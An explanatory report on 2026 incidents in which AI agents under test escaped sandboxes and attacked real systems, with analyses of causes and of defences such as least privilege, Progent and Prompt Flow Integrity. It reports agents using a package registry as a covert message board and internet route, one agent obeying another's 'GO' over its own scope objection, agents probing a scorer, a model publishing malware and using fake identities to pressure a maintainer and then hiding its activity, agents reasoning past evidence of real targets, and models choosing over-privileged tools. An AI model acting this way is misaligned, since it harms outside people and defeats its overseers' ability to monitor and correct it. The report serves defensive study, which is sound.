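The network controls blocked one of the two agents that had taken over their virtual machines, but it then reached the internet through the registry. A stronger sandbox would have made it harder to take over a virtual machine, but other agents had already reached the internet through the registry without doing so. By Lampson's rule, the registry had to be either trustworthy or confined too. OpenAI trusted it to fetch only packages, which was a mistake because of the vulnerabilities.

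The message board didn't depend on a vulnerability. An agent could leave a note using only the access it needed to install packages. Wijk and colleagues understand that the registry software was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. This is usually harmless in a company where colleagues install the same packages. At OpenAI, fixing every vulnerability would have closed this route to the internet but left the agents able to talk to each other.

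The board also gave agents access they hadn't obtained themselves. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a credential it had found on the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset on Hugging Face. The registry also served as a memory that outlasted the agents. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access. A list of an agent's components would include the registry, if at all, as a tool for installing software.

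The research model also retained what it had learned after the board was erased on July 6. OpenAI notes that this model had trained while agents had a message board and unintended internet access. In one of its training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

No trust boundary separated one agent's notes from another agent's context. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and objected, in its reasoning, that its task did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no authority over Hugging Face's systems and was not the first agent's principal. Triedman and colleagues had found a similar weakness in systems where an agent trusts a subagent's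 report, but here nobody had delegated any work.

A few agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the task, to get information for the others. A test of one agent alone in its sandbox could not have revealed this behaviour. OpenAI would have had to treat the agents and the registry as one system to judge whether the test environment was secure.

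### Two explanations of the motive

Both accounts trace the incident partly to tasks that agents could not solve. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find and use the board.

An unsolved task may still be possible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That is more than 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent obtained the string, so models could get credit for some impossible tasks by other means.

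The accounts differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI wrote that they did it to get test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, and OpenAI's technical report likewise describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

By then, the agents could produce the correct string for any task. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they found the method within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject a string unless they had obtained it through the intended vulnerability. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer checked this. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the strings and received full marks without attacking anyone.

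The investigators' evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. About 60% seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most showed some interest in both, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, so the exact split is uncertain. But it's hard to explain the agents' behaviour as only a search for answers, because they already had the strings. OpenAI's summary of August 26 mentions both motives, so the disagreement is now mostly about emphasis.

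Which safeguards would have worked depends on the agent's goal. Keeping solutions off public websites would not have deterred an agent whose goal was to study the scorer. A safe way to report that a task is impossible might have helped in either case. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping.

### What the outside investigators could check

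OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dates from July 7 or later. They did not examine the first message board in May, the later attack on OpenAI's network, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for fixing them. OpenAI's account is the main source for these topics.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and eventually had about 1,300. They estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not run the main research model or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

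The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The number of messages is probably reliable because it comes from a copy of the registry's contents, but the figure of 700 attackers and the findings about motive depend on a model's classifications.

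METR took no payment for the work, but the investigators used free computing credits from OpenAI worth roughly $400,000. They write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### OpenAI's new isolation

OpenAI concludes that blocking direct internet access "proved insufficient" because shared services and other connected systems can provide "transitive paths" out of a sandbox. A path is transitive if it runs through another system. The agent is allowed to contact the registry, and the registry is allowed to contact the internet, so the agent can reach the internet through the registry. To find these paths, an engineer has to trace the connections of every service the sandbox can use, as well as the sandbox's own.

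During its initial response, OpenAI removed the registry from the research environment and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. It is now introducing more permanent rules. High-risk workloads may not have direct or transitive internet access, but for specific purposes they can use a service that supplies cached internet material. Two independent layers of network controls restrict these workloads, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services.

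Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a hijacked service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI assumes that some part of the system will fail, and wants few or no ways out to remain even if agents take over an entire cluster. It is also developing tools that use its own models to test these limits regularly.

Separate layers seem well worth having, since the outbound network controls held on July 9 even after an agent had taken over its virtual machine. The cached internet service will need close attention because it is another shared service. In May, agents used OpenAI's earlier web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face with exposed credentials, so a service for retrieving information from the internet also let them change something there.

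The published changes also deal more fully with routes to the internet than with contact between agents. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and has expanded the monitoring of their written reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Those measures depend on a model or a monitor recognising the problem. If agents could not see what others wrote or requested in a shared service, they could not use it as a message board at all, but OpenAI might have to fetch and store the same packages many times.

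## Tests that reached real systems through open connections

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a vulnerability to reach the internet. In tests by Anthropic and AISI, agents also attacked real companies and people, but their internet connection was already open, by mistake in Anthropic's tests and on purpose in AISI's. In those tests, little besides the model's own judgement kept an agent from attacking strangers.

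### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents by the next day. Before announcing them on July 30, Anthropic made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The search had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access and a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses.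 Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic also didn't specify which systems were in scope. The incidents involved seven runs. In each run, a single agent worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's products.

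| Model | Runs | What it reached | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | An outsider's computer, where it read one person's information | It almost never considered that the computer might be unrelated to the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it |
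| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A public software registry, then a security company's database | It explained the signs away and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | An unrelated company's application | It decided the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |

In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account. It stopped when it lost access to the company's system.

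Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the registry most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One system leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to open the company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

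Two of the incidents began after the model lost access to its target. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it elsewhere. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the run going. It tried to end the task seven more times. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending an impossible task. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns of losing its target. A reliable way to stop might therefore have prevented at least one of the attacks, even with the internet connection open.

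### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It used "alignment failure" to mean that the model itself had not acted as its developers intended. Anthropic thought the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for parts of a simulation, because it had told them they had no internet access. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the most recent of the three it then knew about, had stopped without being asked.

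By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, since its main evidence was the models' own writing. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and to recklessness, in which it continues a task even though this could cause harm.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only about 1%. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so while working on the task.

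The researchers also replayed parts of the runs by restarting a model from a chosen point in the transcript, usually after changing something it had seen, to see what it did next. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, they added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. A direct statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from using that route, though in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

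Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, because the model had already identified the company as real. But a notice on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, nearly all of it reading, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

The research model's decision to stop proved less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

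Replays are imperfect evidence because a model that finds harmful actions already in its transcript may be more inclined to continue them, and because Anthropic relied on other models to grade most of the results. Anthropic puts more trust in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. Still, the difference between 79% and 1% is hard to explain as an honest mistake about the environment, and the September explanation seems better supported. Anthropic also maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, so the operational failure is still part of the explanation.

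To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

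The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was fake, which was true in this exercise. The 31% and 33% figures are therefore hard to interpret. A model that attacks only simulated people may be harmless, but Mythos 5 had also written that its targets were simulated when it attacked real ones.

### AISI's test with internet access

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that agents had been targeting real people, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI had run a security exercise 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks, and its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

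AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's other systems. The sandbox therefore protected AISI but not people elsewhere on the internet.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that a student in Texas warned the maintainer about the malware. The agent then tried to discredit the student from a separate account and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In that respect, the case was worse than Anthropic's own four incidents, in which the company had found no attempt at concealment.

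The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had communicated through a package registry inside the company's network, but AISI's agents could communicate on a public website, so separating the AISI agents' sandboxes could not prevent it.

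The exercise was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in AISI's prompt led the agent to think there was no permitted solution. The mistake can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or stay off the open internet. It writes that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, so it was already relying on the models' judgement.

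### The October analyses

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour in this test. Anthropic had left the case out of its September assessment, but now described the model's conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

AISI's analysis tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if given more information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the harness's summary of the agent's earlier work at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue with simulated tool results.

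After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. Even with all 16 edits, it continued in all 25 replays. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25. They note that an operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where the model might give it more weight.

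Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for Claude, although many human programmers use Claude. It sometimes argued that the exercise's designers must have intended this route into the network because the others were blocked. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning", similar to what Anthropic had described in September.

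They also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
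| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are far below the 31% and 33% that Anthropic measured. Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful actions, including faking an identity, and used different scenarios. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but an operator shouldn't treat either set of figures as a prediction for its own systems.

The two zeros in the table probably have different causes. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were easier to overcome. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

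The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better judgement and how much from recognising the test.

### Meta and Google

Meta and Google have reported similar incidents, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite as evidence that the problem is not limited to one developer. Meta's August 2026 statement concerns a third-party cybersecurity evaluation of its model Muse Spark 1.1. In September, NBC News reported Google's statement that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. At least four developers have therefore had a model enter or attack real systems during testing in 2026.

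Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and AISI, which were investigating their own tests. Both have arranged to give METR access for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and covers staff interviews and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Stated, enforced and intended limits

An operator can state a limit in the prompt, and the network can enforce one. Neither necessarily matches the limit that the operator meant.

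| Limit | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | No internet access; nothing about which systems were in scope | Some targets excluded; no rule against using the internet or deceiving people |
| Enforced by the network | Nothing that kept the agents off the internet | Separation from AISI's other systems, but an open internet connection |
| Meant by the operator | Attack only the fictional targets | Download tools from the internet, but attack only the simulated network |

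Anthropic's statement that the models had no internet access described the network but did not forbid them to do anything. It may have made matters worse, because a model that believes it has no internet access can reason that whatever it finds through a working connection must be a simulation. Anthropic suggested in July that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had truthfully said that it had internet access.

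The same mistake could happen in an office. Suppose a firm tells its AI assistant that the mail tool can't send messages outside the firm, but nobody has set the tool to block them. The assistant might then assume that any address that works is internal, and send a confidential contract to a supplier. The firm would have done better to say nothing about the tool's limits until someone had checked them.

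AISI's list of excluded targets had a different weakness, because no list can include everyone on the internet. A few of Mythos 5's answers included the argument that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because he wasn't on the list. A list of permitted targets would be safer, since it would exclude everyone else by default. Anthropic gave its models no such list and now thinks one would probably have helped.

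The limit that matters to people outside the test is the one the operator intended, but only the operator knows it. The real company had the right name and the network allowed the connection, so Opus 4.7 guessed that its operator wanted it to attack that company. Being able to reach a system is poor evidence of permission, especially in a test that somebody may have set up incorrectly.

### Whether a model's judgement can replace a missing limit

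Some results give reason for optimism about models' judgement. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone when the operator clearly forbade the attack, and the research model gave up its broken task when it had a proper way to do so. In simulations, most of the newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5.

Anthropic also has evidence that training can improve judgement. Some of its training exercises set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting that it can't be done. Anthropic left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning was about 4.1 for the finished model and 2.8 for a version trained on more of these exercises.

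But a model that behaves well in one situation may not in another. When Anthropic put Opus 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, but at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours on the network, it almost always went ahead. Anthropic's tests before release also failed to reveal how badly Mythos 5 might behave, so a firm buying a model is unlikely to find out for itself.

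Instructions weaken as the agent works. Just before Mythos 5 was about to do something harmful, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped only 40% of the time. These agents took hundreds or thousands of actions, so a sentence at the start of the prompt might have little influence by the end, while a network rule would still apply in full.

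Monitoring the agent with another model doesn't fully solve this either. Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact transcript monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This result calls for some caution about Anthropic's wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, though that search did find the Mythos 5 incident again.

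As with prompt injection, even a low rate produces many attempts over enough exercises. At the 1% rate that AISI measured for Opus 5, a laboratory that ran 10,000 such exercises could expect about 100 attempts to deliver malicious code. A model's judgement is therefore a poor substitute for a network limit, although it is useful as a second defence. AISI (2026) similarly writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

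Anthropic's tests could simply have blocked internet access, because the agents did not need it. AISI's case is harder because its agents had a legitimate use for the internet, and cutting them off would have made the test less realistic. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. A rule that let agents download a tool from GitHub but not open an account or post anything would come much closer to what AISI intended. To enforce it, the proxy would have to distinguish between operations on the same website as well as between websites.

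## Capability scoping and least privilege

Two old ideas in computer security help with rules like the one AISI needed, which would let agents download tools from GitHub but not post there. People often confuse them, but capability scoping concerns the form of authority and least privilege concerns the amount. In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities, which are tokens for particular operations on one object. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made least privilege a design principle, under which every program and user should have only the authority the job requires.

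Capabilities and least privilege can exist separately. The Railway token in the PocketOS case worked much like a capability, since any program that held it could use it, but it allowed far more than managing web domains. A file server can apply least privilege without tokens by keeping a list of who may open each file.

The form matters for agents because of the confused deputy problem. If the file server requires a capability token, an office assistant without one for the contracts can't open them, even though the employee can.

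The owner of a capability can hand out a token for an intermediary that forwards requests, and later switch the intermediary off. Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro made this point in 2003 in reply to a common worry that nobody could take a capability back after handing it out. An agent's harness can serve as the intermediary by holding the real credentials and no longer forwarding requests once the task is over.

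### One mailbox with two kinds of access

The office assistant could handle the supplier's invoice with a general credential for the employee's mailbox, or with a token that only lets it read and reply to one conversation with that supplier. The table shows what a hijacked assistant could do through its mail tools in each case.

| Harmful action | General credential | Token for one conversation |
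|---|---|---|
| Search years of mail for contracts or passwords | Possible | Blocked |
| Send private mail to a stranger | Possible | Blocked |
| Ask the accounts department to pay a fraudster | Possible | Blocked |
| Delete messages | Possible | Blocked |
| Give the supplier false information or agree to a higher price | Possible | Possible |
| Tell the supplier anything else in the context | Possible | Possible |

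The narrow token also limits who can hijack the assistant by email. A stranger's message isn't part of the conversation, so it never enters the context. The supplier, or a criminal who had taken over the supplier's mailbox, could still send hostile text.

However, the assistant can no longer finish the original task, which ends with a message to the accounts department. The firm could add a token for sending one message there, but this would bring back the risk of a fraudulent payment. Least privilege can't remove a risk that comes with the task itself, so the firm would still need another check, such as phoning the supplier before paying a new bank account.

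The mail provider may not offer such a narrow token, though some services come closer. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) note in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that Google Drive has one permission for files the user has explicitly shared with an app and another, more tightly controlled, for every file. If a provider offers only broad access, the harness can hold the general credential itself and check each tool call against its own rules.

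### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks tool calls in this way. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments, the details the model fills in. For example, a rule might allow the mail tool only if the recipient is the supplier. Ordinary software, rather than a model, applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

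The firm, the developer and the user can write permanent rules and rank them by priority. A language model writes the other rules for each task. It bases the initial rules on only the employee's request and the list of tools, so a stranger's email can't influence them.

The request often doesn't reveal everything the task will need. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in a colleague's email. Only after opening the email does the agent learn that it must read other messages and post a summary on Slack. Progent updates the rules as follows:

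1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the rules might need to change. It sees which call the agent made, but not the result.
2. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
3. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the current rules block.
4. If they wouldn't, Progent adopts the new rules immediately. If they would, the change needs approval.

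If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, Progent automatically adopts new rules P′ only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow. A hostile email might trick the model into proposing a rule that allows mail to a stranger, but the solver would detect that the rule expands the permitted set.

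When Progent blocks a call, it normally sends the model an error message with the reason and a suggestion to try other tools or arguments. The agent can then continue with the legitimate task. A rule can instead have Progent stop the agent or prompt the user to decide what to do.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks that place hostile text in tool results. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

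In these runs, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The results therefore provide little evidence about monotonic confinement, which protects the user only if someone can refuse an expansion. They mostly show how well GPT-4o writes rules. The initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate was 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed this person was careful enough to reject malicious recipients and unrestricted payments. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

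Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to make the model loosen Progent's rules, which raised the success rate only slightly. This is encouraging, though the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues show how much a longer search can change such results. Progent also can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls. For this reason, Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks in which hostile text persuades the agent to choose a different hotel. A false account number in the supplier's own conversation would be a similar problem for the office assistant.

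### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim and colleagues split the agent into a trusted agent and an untrusted one. The trusted agent has the user's full credentials but normally can't see untrusted text. When a tool returns such text, the system stores it and gives the trusted agent a numbered label instead. If the trusted agent needs a detail from the text, such as a date, it asks the untrusted agent, which has a much weaker access token. By default, this token grants no access, so the untrusted agent can only read the text it receives. The trusted agent receives the answer as a label too.

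The trusted agent can use a label in a tool call without seeing the text behind it. The system alerts the user if the text would enter the final answer or an action that the weaker token doesn't permit. It also alerts her if the trusted agent would follow instructions in the text. She sees the text, its source and its proposed use, and decides whether to allow that use. The labels make this design partly a form of information-flow control.

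Attacks on a GPT-4o agent affected 81% of AgentDojo tasks without protection and none with Prompt Flow Integrity. But Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the user received an alert, because the user might refuse the action. A user who approved everything would have much less protection. The system raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 if it had asked about every tool call.

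The protection also made the agent less useful. GPT-4o completed 62% of the AgentDojo tasks with it and 81% without it, though attacks often succeeded during the tasks it completed without protection. Across the models tested, most of the new failures happened because the trusted agent used the labels incorrectly. Tasks took 63% longer and cost 88% more, and on a separate set of file-handling tasks both time and cost more than tripled. Newer models might handle the labels better.

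### Models that choose stronger tools than they need

When an agent has several tools that can do the same job, it may choose one with more power than necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 simulated tasks, such as changing an employee's manager in the company's records. Any of six tools can complete that task alone. Three make the change through the normal personnel system, while the other three are more powerful and bypass its checks, for example by writing directly to the database.

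The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call succeeds. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones.

Of the 11 models tested, six did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was highest for Qwen3-8B, at 64.9%, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Models did this more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database likewise looked for another credential after running into a problem.

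Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices, which makes sense because the tasks were legitimate and gave the models nothing to refuse. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models to prefer the ordinary tools and retry them after an error. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. A prompt telling the models to follow least privilege helped less, especially after several errors.

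Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 tasks with eight models. They tested the same kind of prompt and a note in each tool's description stating how much privilege the tool carries, both separately and together. They point out that the original measure misses cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a retry would have worked. The table therefore shows how often the five larger models completed the task without using a powerful tool.

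| Model | No help | Prompt | Privilege notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 19.9% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 39.5% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 68.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 30.0% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The notes alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. With Qwen3.5-397B, they cut the original measure from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the share of tasks completed safely rose by less than 3 percentage points. The prompt probably did more because it told the models to retry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks less impressive here than in the original test. It rarely used a powerful tool, but without help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means.

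Even in the best case, a model completed fewer than 70% of the tasks without a powerful tool. Prompts and notes are easy to add and worth using, but a company can get a stronger guarantee by not connecting the powerful tools. An assistant that only needs to submit personnel forms, for example, doesn't need a tool that writes to the database.

### Website limits and the Rule of Two

Such rules are harder to write for a browser agent, which works by clicking and typing. The same kind of click can post a comment or delete a project, so a rule about clicks would be almost useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a research system, ceLLMate, that checks the web requests the clicks produce. These requests show more clearly what the agent is doing, but the system needs help from each website's developers to interpret them.

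Commercial products mostly limit agents by website. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, users could grant or withdraw access to individual sites, and Anthropic blocked some categories of sites, including financial services. In December 2025, Google described a finer limit for Chrome's agent, which distinguishes sites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type. A research subagent could then read a supplier's website without being able to submit a form there. But on sites where the agent may type, the limit doesn't distinguish harmless comments from harmful ones.

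Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, limits combinations of abilities. In any one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as human approval. This rule is adapted from one for web browsers. According to Kim and colleagues, the browser rule is never to combine untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege.

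The office assistant has all three of Meta's properties. The firm could comply with the rule by letting it draft emails but not send them. The rule is useful because an engineer can apply it without knowing exactly what each task will involve. It is also crude, because an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, an agent that handles booking requests from strangers could delete the wrong bookings even without access to private data. When an agent needs all three properties, its safety may depend on how well a person checks its actions.

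### Whether people check what they approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

A study funded by Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command during a coding session. It replaced one prompt in the session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 professional testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

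The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the result. Anthropic also used the study to promote its alternative, auto mode. But even if developers were twice as careful with their own code, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Approval prompts often don't give people enough information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. If the command runs a script, approving it also approves whatever the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) emphasises that the action itself sometimes lacks the necessary information. An email asking the accounts department to pay an invoice looks the same whether the bank account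 belongs to the supplier or a fraudster.

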